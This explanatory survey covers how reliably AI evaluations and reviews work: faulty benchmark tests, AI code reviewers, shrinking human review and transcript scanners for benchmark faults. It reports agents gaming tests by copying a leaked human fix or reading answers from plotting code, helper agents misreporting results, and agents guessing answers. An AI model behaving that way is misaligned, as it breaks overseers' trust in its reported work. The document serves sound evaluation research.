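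The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faulty tasks the audit didn't cover. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for a large part of the remaining failures.

Three experts had reviewed each task in 2024, when OpenAI chose 500 of 1,699 candidates to exclude those with faulty tests. But the experts had no record of a capable model repeatedly failing the same task. In the later audit, o3's failures showed which tasks to check, and engineers then worked out whether the model or the test was at fault.

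Models played a larger part in a separate check for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the answers during training. For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns to see how much of the original fix they could reproduce. A judge rated how much each reply revealed, and people reviewed the strongest cases. Every model tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Scanners can also check transcripts of SWE-bench runs for the use of leaked answers.

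OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents with access to the code then examined each flagged task. They could run the tests, read nearby files to see whether a vague instruction had an obvious meaning in that project, and study why earlier attempts had failed. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.

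Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the original fix before seeing the pipeline's analysis. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), compared with 200 (27.4%) for the agents and the researcher. When the agents reported a particular kind of fault, the engineers agreed 74% of the time.

The two reviews differed most over tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. A plausible explanation is that an overly strict test produces failed attempts to investigate, while nobody has a reason to look into the passes from a lenient one. A reviewer has to work out what a complete fix would involve to notice that a test is too lenient.

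OpenAI estimates from the two results that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any faults the filter missed. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if only 70% are sound, at least ten percentage points of its score came from broken ones. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

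If tests can't show whether a change is correct, another model can review it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early attempt, CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to critique code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, which gave them a reference for judging critiques. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered code, spending about 50 minutes on each example.

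Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but they also reported far more trivial or non-existent problems. In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than the reviews of contractors working alone.

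Most of the code was short extracts, and CriticGPT could not search a larger project. Later benchmarks use real pull requests with the surrounding code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents one with 1,800 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and two private codebases. Its reference set consists of bugs that people had confirmed. People caught some of these before the merge, in comments that led to a fix, and found others only afterwards.

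On the open-source pull requests, the best reviewer was an agent running Claude Opus 5 with a high reasoning setting. Its first five comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those they found later. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had got past whatever review the change originally received. However, the agent's comments still missed more than a third of them, and the reference set excludes bugs that nobody has noticed.

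*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), published in March, reported much lower results. Four review tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, found about 40% of the recorded issues. Newer models may explain some of the difference from the October result, but the benchmarks also contain different faults, so the difference doesn't measure seven months of progress.

The October study found that agents did worse on large pull requests, pull requests that mixed several kinds of change, and bug fixes. In some cases the agents trusted a misleading description of the change, and people may have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that an agent's written explanation can make a human reviewer more likely to accept the agent's stated intent. The researchers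 relied on AI companies' public descriptions of their procedures and did not observe reviews, so they did not measure this risk.

### False comments and comments that engineers act on

In a benchmark built from known bugs, the catch rate measures how many of those bugs a reviewer finds, not how many of its comments are correct. A reviewer could reach 79.6% even if its other four comments were wrong. *CR-Bench* (2026) found that agents either kept their comments precise but missed serious bugs, or caught more bugs but produced a lot of noise. Its successor, CR-Bench-v2, therefore measures both the share of known bugs that an agent finds and the share of its comments that are useful. Three judges score the comments. They can check whether a comment identifies a known bug by comparing it with the bug and its fix, but they have no comparable reference for judging whether a comment is useful.

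*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. They accepted 36.4% of its reviews, meaning that they changed the code or opened a ticket for later work. Another 7.3% led to discussion, and developers rejected the remaining 56.3%.

Developers rejected 35.8% of the reviews that claimed a functional defect, judging them invalid. This is the closest figure here to a rate of false comments, although developers can wrongly dismiss real bugs. The most common objection to reviews about maintainability was that the suggestion didn't fit the project's practices. The reviewer may have been right about good practice in general without knowing how that team works.

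Other studies report very different shares of comments acted on:

- In one production line, engineers accepted 84% of the security comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java, according to *iCodeReviewer* (2025).
- At Beko, users resolved 73.8% of automated comments, a figure cited in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026).
- *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate of about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which flags departures from the company's written coding guidance.
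- *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) cites a large analysis in which developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of agents' comments, compared with 60% of comments from people.

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the task and in what the researchers counted. Checking for a few known security faults is easier than commenting on anything. "Resolved" can also mean only that someone closed the discussion. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that closing a thread, or even applying a suggested edit, does not establish that the problem is gone. A high share of resolved comments shows that engineers found the comments worth a response, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed.

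*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* notes that the same company's models often both write and review the code, which could create shared biases, much like the leniency that judges showed towards their own wrong answers.

### The same gap in research

Research papers also combine engineering, which a reviewer can check by running it, with choices that call for judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables have shifted away from what it was built to handle. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference.

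The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They did the engineering without help, except that the researchers patched one bug in the software around the model. The main agent caught all five cases of helper agents misreporting results that the researchers later identified, because it had instructions to check the helpers' work.

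Both papers failed. The original authors gave them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, where 1 is a strong reject. Their objections were mostly about how the agents had chosen and interpreted the experiments:

- The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave little justification for them.
- In the paper on shifting data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".
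- The papers added little to earlier work.
- The writing was so dense and heavily qualified that the reviewers struggled to tell what the agents had done and which findings mattered.

Rerunning the code would not have revealed any of this. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents, which had supplied scripts to reproduce every result, had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the experts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and usually returned a weak reject for papers that the experts firmly rejected. The agents needed to rethink the research, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting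 early drafts.

These reviews show little about whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Measuring the AI reviewer's specificity would require testing it on acceptable papers as well.

The experiment covered only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the problem. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced similar faults, which makes it less likely that the faults came from one model or its software.

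### When people cannot keep up

Coding agents have made code changes much faster to produce, but careful human review still takes time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

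The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this mainly by giving more of the work to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

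The remaining human reviews also included comments less often. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that people's capacity for detailed review hardly grew. It doesn't prove that they stopped checking, because an approval without comment may follow a careful reading.

The median code change grew from 35 to 61 lines. This complicates the company's new arrangement because AI reviewers catch fewer bugs in large pull requests.

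This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so the shift was probably larger than at most firms. Open-source AI projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. For those with traceable AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it.

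He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality on the coarse measures available. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones, called reverts, fell slightly.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality because the approval process changed late in the study, when the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate could hold steady or even rise while the code gets worse.

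The revert rate is more informative, since badly broken changes would probably have led to more reverts. But it doesn't count bugs that nobody has noticed, problems that developers repaired instead of reverting, or code that works but is hard to maintain. It can also hide a rise in the number of reverts. Reverts per developer increased 1.4-fold, but the rate fell because pull requests per developer increased 1.8-fold.

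Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster, by 2.6 times per developer. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is some evidence that the new code wasn't causing the increase. He and colleagues had no records linking each fix to the change that introduced the bug, so they could not tell how many bugs were old and how many came from the AI-written code.

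## Scanning transcripts for a named fault

A coding agent may fail a test because a tool was broken or the instructions were unclear, or pass because it found the answer in a file and copied it. Evaluators can't detect either problem from the score alone, so they have to look at the transcript. A transcript scanner has a narrower job than a general code reviewer, since a person has already described the one fault it should look for.

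### Reviews that changed how people read a score

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a review of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity exercises. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. The reviewers first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noticed that one model, which they call B4, often refused to take part.

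About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its low score was therefore not evidence that it couldn't solve those tasks.

A keyword search confirmed the refusals and found a usage-policy warning in 31% of another model's transcripts. AISI used a model as a scanner mainly for behaviour that is harder to find with keywords, such as giving up partway and telling the user what to do instead. GPT-4.1 read a subset of the transcripts one message at a time, which worked better than giving it whole transcripts. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30. The reviewers spot-checked the scanner's results but didn't measure its error rate, so the best-supported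 finding came from reading, counting and keyword searches.

Keyword searches work less well when the fault has no fixed wording. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in cybersecurity transcripts by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They caught a few but missed others, because models refused in many different ways.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project, compiled 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. Its team used Docent, a tool from Transluce, to ask yes-or-no questions about six kinds of problem in the transcripts. Mohl and colleagues report that the analysis exposed a bug that leaked data to one agent, and flaws in the prompts of another benchmark. In many failed runs, the agent also did not follow its instructions.

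In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it used AI tools to find and fix examples of cheating in its own evaluations. Such discoveries show that a scanner can be useful. To learn how many faults it misses, someone has to compare its verdicts with labels on both flagged and unflagged transcripts.

### Building a scanner

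AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. It includes scanners for refusals, for calls to unavailable tools and for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Researchers can also write their own. UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven steps, which Dubois and colleagues illustrate with their refusal scanner:

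1. Decide what the analysis is for. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust the results of a cybersecurity benchmark.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them, including passes and failures of different lengths. An agent that succeeds in surprisingly few steps may have found a shortcut.
4. Turn the broad question into something a transcript can show. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it refuse, either openly or by giving up?"
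5. Write the scanner and decide what it will read, such as only the tool calls or only the agent's reasoning.
6. Check a sample of the results against human labels or another reference.
7. Use the results, either to fix the evaluation or as data for further analysis.

Researchers usually alternate between designing a scanner and checking it against human labels. But each time they change the scanner's instructions to match those labels, the labels become less useful for testing how it will do on other transcripts. Mohl and colleagues therefore developed their scanners on one set of transcripts and tested them on another.

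### Four faults in agent benchmarks

Their study, published in July 2026, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners for faults in agent benchmarks. The researchers started from an existing checklist with 30 criteria for whether a benchmark's tasks and scoring are valid. Eleven of these were well suited to transcript analysis, because a fault would leave evidence that a person or scanner could confirm. From this group they developed scanners for four faults:

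- **Ground truth access:** the agent can get the answer, or information that gives it away, without doing the intended task.
- **Tool failure:** something the task requires, such as a website or a programming interface, doesn't work.
- **Answer format ambiguity:** the instructions don't make clear what form the answer should take, so the scoring may reject a correct answer.
- **Guessing vulnerability:** there are so few plausible answers that an agent has a reasonable chance of guessing correctly.

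People and scanners graded each fault from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of the fault |
| 1 | Possible fault, but the evidence is ambiguous |
| 2 | Clear fault that doesn't appear to affect the validity of the result |
| 3 | Clear fault that affects whether the agent passes |

For example, an agent that found a solution online but still failed would get a 2 for ground truth access, and one that used the solution to pass would get a 3. The researchers counted a score of 2 or 3 as a flag.

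Five reviewers graded 770 transcripts for the development set without seeing any scanner output. The researchers used these grades to improve the scanners' instructions, then froze the instructions before the final test. The development and test sets both included SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from published research, but with different tasks in each. The test set also had three benchmarks that were not used in development. KernelBench has agents write code for graphics processors, Tau2 simulates customer service, and CVE-Bench has agents attack vulnerable web applications.

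The human-reviewed test set contained 742 transcripts, counting a transcript twice if people checked it for two of the four faults. Because faults were rare, the researchers aimed to review 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't for each benchmark, then reweighted the results to represent the full set.

Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 500 transcripts, and people review 25 of the flagged transcripts and 25 of the unflagged ones. Each reviewed transcript represents 2 transcripts in the flagged group and 18 in the unflagged group, so one fault found in the unflagged group counts as 18 missed faults.

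Reweighting lowered GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity to answer format ambiguity from 70% to 25%. The model had flagged 14 of the 20 faulty transcripts that people reviewed, but the six it missed represented many more faulty transcripts among those nobody had reviewed.

### How often the scanners were right

The reweighted test results were:

| Fault | Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
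|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Ground truth access | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Answer format ambiguity | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Guessing vulnerability | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
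| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

When a study reports only F1 and sensitivity, readers can work out the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{sensitivity}}{2 \times \text{sensitivity} - F_1}$$

For GPT-5.4, this gives a precision of about 0.61 on guessing and 0.17 on tool failure, which match the published figures apart from rounding. About three in five of its guessing flags were correct, while its tool-failure flags included roughly five false alarms for every real fault.

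Much of that difference comes from the base rate. GPT-5.4's specificity was slightly higher for tool failure than for guessing, but the published figures imply that around 20% of the transcripts were vulnerable to guessing and only about 3% to 6% had a tool failure. If the base rate for guessing had been 5%, the same scanner's precision would have been about 26% instead of 62%.

When checking for tool failures, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17% of the faulty transcripts and 8% of the faultless ones, so its flags were of little use to a reviewer. The 17% figure is very uncertain because people confirmed only ten tool failures in the whole test. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's sensitivity runs from 0% to 46%, and GPT-5.4's runs from 42% to 100%.

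Combining the scanners helped with some faults. For answer format ambiguity, counting a flag from either scanner raised sensitivity from 0.45 with Sonnet alone to 0.61. For guessing, averaging the two scores and rounding down raised precision to 0.79 but reduced sensitivity to 0.52.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were their developers' latest mid-tier models when Mohl and colleagues chose them. The researchers improved the instructions by hand but didn't try to maximize performance, so they regard the results as a reasonable lower bound. Newer models may do better, although some errors came from missing information about the benchmark.

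### Errors from missing context

CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out some software packages because setting up the environment is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often scored the resulting difficulties as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated them as intentional. The scanner's instructions excluded packages an agent could install from what counted as tools, but this general rule didn't prevent the error.

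A human reviewer might want to know about these set-up problems. They were by far the most common reason for failure on the medium-difficulty tasks, so the scores were a weaker measure of whether agents could reproduce research. The set-up problems also masked other faults, such as commands that timed out. Whether the missing packages count as a benchmark fault depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

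On CVE-Bench, the scanners for ground truth access flagged almost every run. Agents in this benchmark are supposed to look for information that the application's owner would want to keep private. A scanner without that context can easily misclassify the intended work as cheating.

Another misunderstanding arose in a Tau2 conversation where a customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the customer service agent replied with the order number and a tracking number. GPT-5.4 treated this as leaked information and gave the transcript a 3. Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer gave it a 0. Sonnet explained that customers know what they bought but rely on the agent for order numbers. The development set had no conversations with a simulated customer, so the researchers had no chance to correct this kind of error.

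These mistakes can affect every run of a benchmark in the same way. Running the same scanner again is unlikely to help much. In a development test, repeated runs of GPT-5.4's ground truth access scanner agreed fairly closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74, which treats larger differences in score as more serious disagreements. Telling the scanner what the task permits would address the cause more directly.

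### Real faults in the transcripts

The scanners also found faults that Mohl and colleagues believe nobody had reported before. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was told to run three scripts and read two labels from the resulting graph. Instead, it read the labels in the plotting script's code and submitted them without running anything. A person and Sonnet 4.6 both scored this as a 3.

Other CORE-Bench questions were easy to guess or had unclear answer formats. Agents sometimes guessed a result that is common in scientific papers, such as a p-value below 0.05, without completing the analysis. On a question about the colour of a line, "light blue" could be marked wrong because the expected answer was "blue".

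In a SWE-bench Verified run, the agent searched the project's history, found the human-written fix for the bug, and copied it, including an explanatory comment. GPT-5.4, acting as the scanner, identified the command that displayed the fix in message 69 and the matching code in message 86. People already knew that agents could find solutions this way in this benchmark, but the scanner located the evidence in this run.

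Reviewers can struggle to find faults like the copied fix without help. The final code shows only a good solution, and a reviewer who reads the whole transcript still has to connect two messages that are far apart. Checking those messages takes much less work once a scanner has pointed to both.

Even when a transcript clearly shows what an agent did, it can be hard to tell whether the action was a fault. In one CVE-Bench run, the agent used a secret key without finding it in the application, apparently because it remembered the key from training. Both scanners detected this and gave it a 1, as did the human reviewer. None of them could determine whether the agent had benefited from a leaked answer or had made fair use of public knowledge.

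### How reliable the human grades are

The reviewers who graded the test set saw the scanners' output, which may have influenced their grades. People graded the development set without seeing that output, so comparing scores on the two sets gives a rough check for this influence. For ground truth access and tool failure, the F1 scores were fairly similar on both sets, except that GPT-5.4's score on tool failure rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

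Agreement on the full 0-to-3 scale changed more. For answer format ambiguity, GPT-5.4's weighted kappa with the human grades rose from 0.19 on the development set to 0.74 on the test set, and Sonnet's rose from 0.14 to 0.49. A scanner normally does somewhat worse on new material than on the transcripts used to develop it, so some of the increase could come from reviewers following the scanner's scores. But the two sets also contained different benchmarks, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

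Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a fault. They discussed ambiguous cases as a group to reach a consensus, but those labels are still less certain than an answer key. Many transcripts that people scored as 1 received a higher score from a scanner. Because a 2 counts as a flag and a 1 doesn't, a one-point difference in judgment can produce a false alarm.

A better test would have some reviewers grade the transcripts with the scanners' output and others grade them without it. Comparing the two groups' grades would show how much the scanners influence reviewers and how many additional faults the scanners help them find.

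### What a clean scan can rule out

A scan that finds no faults can still provide evidence about a benchmark. Ruling out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes about 75 clean transcripts if the scan catches 80% of faults, or about 120 if it catches 50%.

Mohl and colleagues chose 50% as a conservative assumption for scanners, but five of the eight sensitivities they went on to measure were lower. The same calculation with some of the measured values gives:

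| Scanner and fault | Measured sensitivity | Clean transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, guessing vulnerability | 0.93 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4, answer format ambiguity | 0.25 | 239 |
| Sonnet 4.6, tool failure | 0.17 | 351 |

A stricter limit also requires more transcripts. A perfect reviewer needs 119 transcripts to rule out a fault rate of 2.5% or more, and a reviewer with 50% sensitivity needs 239. Mohl and colleagues give 99 and 199 for the 2.5% limit, but those numbers correspond to a limit of 3%.

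The rule assumes that a person checks every flag and dismisses the false alarms. Without this step, a scanner will rarely give a large benchmark a clean result. GPT-5.4 achieved 89% specificity on tool failure, and at that rate it would flag about 13 of 120 faultless transcripts.

The calculation also treats each transcript as an independent chance to find a fault, which is less reasonable if many transcripts are repeated attempts at the same task. Ten runs of one task may all use the same working tool, and they provide little evidence about tools in other tasks. Evaluators can reduce this problem by sampling more tasks instead of adding more attempts at each.

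Even a perfect scanner can't find a weakness that leaves no trace in the transcripts. During development, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct solution to see whether the scanners would detect this. The agents often attempted the task honestly anyway, and sometimes their own solutions failed. The researchers suggest using agents that deliberately look for shortcuts, which would expose more of these weaknesses.

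Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes more work than ruling out a common fault. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed examples of each fault, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts contain the fault, people would need to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 examples. The test set had 62 confirmed cases of ground truth access and no more than 20 of any other fault.

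### Whether transcripts improve a benchmark audit

Many benchmark faults are visible before any agent attempts the task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which has a model compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring code and software environment. In one case, the instructions specified one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different one.

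The researchers tested BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks. They compared audits that used only the benchmark's files with audits that also used an agent's program, its result and the evaluation log. This additional material didn't include the agent's step-by-step record, although Mohl and colleagues describe it as full transcripts. The table shows how many of 12 known defects each model identified exactly.

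| Model | Benchmark files only | With agent's program, result and log |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 |

The scores suggest that the additional material helped several models find these defects. They don't measure how many defects BenchGuard misses altogether, because BenchGuard first found these defects itself and the benchmark's authors then confirmed them.

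BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provided a more independent test. Experts had already revised 17 of its 50 tasks, correcting 24 issues. Working only from the benchmark files, Claude Opus 4.6 exactly identified 13 of these issues, and the five models together found 20. Adding information from agents' runs gave mixed results. Mohl and colleagues attribute this to using summaries instead of detailed transcripts, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

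BenchGuard also reported many issues that the experts hadn't corrected. Some may have been real defects, such as a reference solution that silently dropped two samples. But when Tu and colleagues reviewed 272 findings that didn't match the experts' revisions, they classified only 24 as strong possible inconsistencies. These fell into five groups, because several models had reported the same problems. The review took less than an hour, so the extra findings were manageable even though most weren't clear defects.

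Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined the value of transcripts on a larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, gives an agent a benchmark's files and prompts it to find faults in each task. They ran it on eight benchmarks, with and without transcripts of agent runs. With the transcripts, it flagged major faults in 8.5% more of the tasks on average.

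These flags are unconfirmed, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the audits improved. People checked 25 major faults that the tool reported on SWE-bench Verified when it had access to transcripts, and fully confirmed 92% of them. Of 56 major faults it reported without transcripts across 12 benchmarks, 73% were fully confirmed. The comparison is encouraging, but part of the difference may come from the choice of benchmarks.

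The two kinds of audit also found different faults. On average, the audit without transcripts flagged only 53% of the major faults found by the audit with transcripts. Transcripts revealed faults that appeared only when the task ran, such as changes in the software environment. Reading the files was better for finding ambiguous task information and leaked tests.

Wang and colleagues checked the tool against repairs to Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark's maintainers had proposed fixes for 21 issues without relying on the tool's findings. With access to transcripts, the tool identified 14 of these issues exactly and another three in part.

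## Finding where a long run went wrong

A scanner looks for a fault that someone has already described. When an agent fails and nobody knows why, a reviewer has to work backwards from the result to the mistake that caused it. Researchers call this failure attribution. It involves three separate questions:

- Did the run fail?
- Which agent or component was responsible? Some systems divide a task between several agents, and the fault may also lie outside all of them, for example in a broken test.
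- At which step did the decisive error occur?

A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Several steps in a run can pass this test, so most benchmarks use the earliest one:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ would have led to success}\,\}$$

This is harder than spotting an odd line, because the definition depends on what would have happened without the mistake. The reviewer has to judge whether the agent later repaired the mistake, whether the mistake came from an earlier step, and whether the rest of the run would otherwise have gone well.

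Here is an invented example, in which an agent has to report how much a charity received in donations in March.

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folder and finds a draft file and a final file |
| 2 | Reads a note explaining that only the final file includes late bank transfers |
| 3 | Loads the draft file |
| 4 | Misspells a column name and gets an error message |
| 5 | Corrects the name and selects the rows for March |
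| 6 | Adds up the amounts and gets £41,200 |
| 7 | Sees that the bank statement shows £48,700, and assumes that it covers a longer period |
| 8 | Submits £41,200 |

Step 4 produces the only error message, but the agent fixes that problem immediately. The first visible sign of a wrong answer comes at step 7. The decisive error is in step 3, which looks like an ordinary file operation. If the agent had loaded the final file, the same later steps would have produced the right total.

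Step 7 arguably passes the test too, since an agent that took the mismatch seriously might have gone back and found the right file. The rule is to take the earliest step that passes, which is step 3. But a developer who wants agents to recover from mistakes might learn more from step 7.

Applying the test properly requires restarting the run at step 3 with the right file, preferably several times, since an agent may act differently on each attempt. Human labellers usually have to imagine the outcome instead.

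### Whether the task was completed

Even establishing that a run failed can be difficult. Computer-use agents operate a desktop by clicking and typing, and a judge may have only screenshots to work from. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five vision-language models, which read images as well as text, as judges of such agents. Each judge received the instruction and the final screenshot, decided whether the task was done, and gave a confidence score. The study compared these decisions with each benchmark's own evaluation of the run.

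| Judge's accuracy | macOSWorld | OSWorld (Linux) | Windows Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 77% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 87% | 73% | 68% |
| InternVL-2 8B | 85% | 72% | 69% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 82% | 68% | 66% |

The paper doesn't say what share of tasks the agents completed, so it is hard to tell how much better these judges did than one that always gave the same verdict. The models are also old, and current ones probably read screenshots better.

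Cohen's kappa between the two best judges was 0.76 on the macOS tasks, 0.66 on Windows and 0.71 on Linux. The lowest value for any pair was 0.54, between GPT-4o and LLaVA on Windows.

Judges that agree may both be wrong. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of the Windows tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 25%, and a kappa of 0.66 implies that they disagreed on at most about 17%. Both must therefore have been wrong on at least 18% of the same tasks, compared with about 7% if their mistakes were unrelated. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would miss all of these shared mistakes.

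The confidence scores look more promising. Sumyk and Kosovan measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.091 on Windows. If it answered "done" whenever its stated probability was above 50%, its confidence in its wrong verdicts averaged at most about 56%. The confidence scores would then be very useful for choosing which runs a person should check. But this result is surprisingly good for a model that was so often wrong, and it needs repeating.

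A single screenshot is often not enough to judge whether a run succeeded, because it may not show whether a file was saved or a setting changed. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that can inspect the live machine after the run. In one case, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other judges accepted the run, but the machine's media store showed the extra clips. In another case, the same two judges rejected a successful run, but the playback database showed that the queue was in the requested order. The developers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't measure how often inspection helps.

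Evidence of an error can also appear on an earlier screen. An agent asked to choose a park gave a plausible answer, but a map shown 18 steps before the end of the run included a closer park. Two of three judges passed the run.

Reference labels for these tasks also contain errors. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked every run that OSWorld-Verified's test scripts had passed and found no false passes. But among the runs the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 successes and another found 35, with 34 in common. The scripts had rejected valid alternative ways of completing the task.

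Human labels can be too generous. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from AgentRewardBench, a human-labeled set, and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. The paper also reports that its judges agreed with people less about how well an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

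### Whether the agent was at fault

Some failures have little to do with the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. An auditor who named a decisive agent error in any of those 12 would have blamed the agent wrongly.

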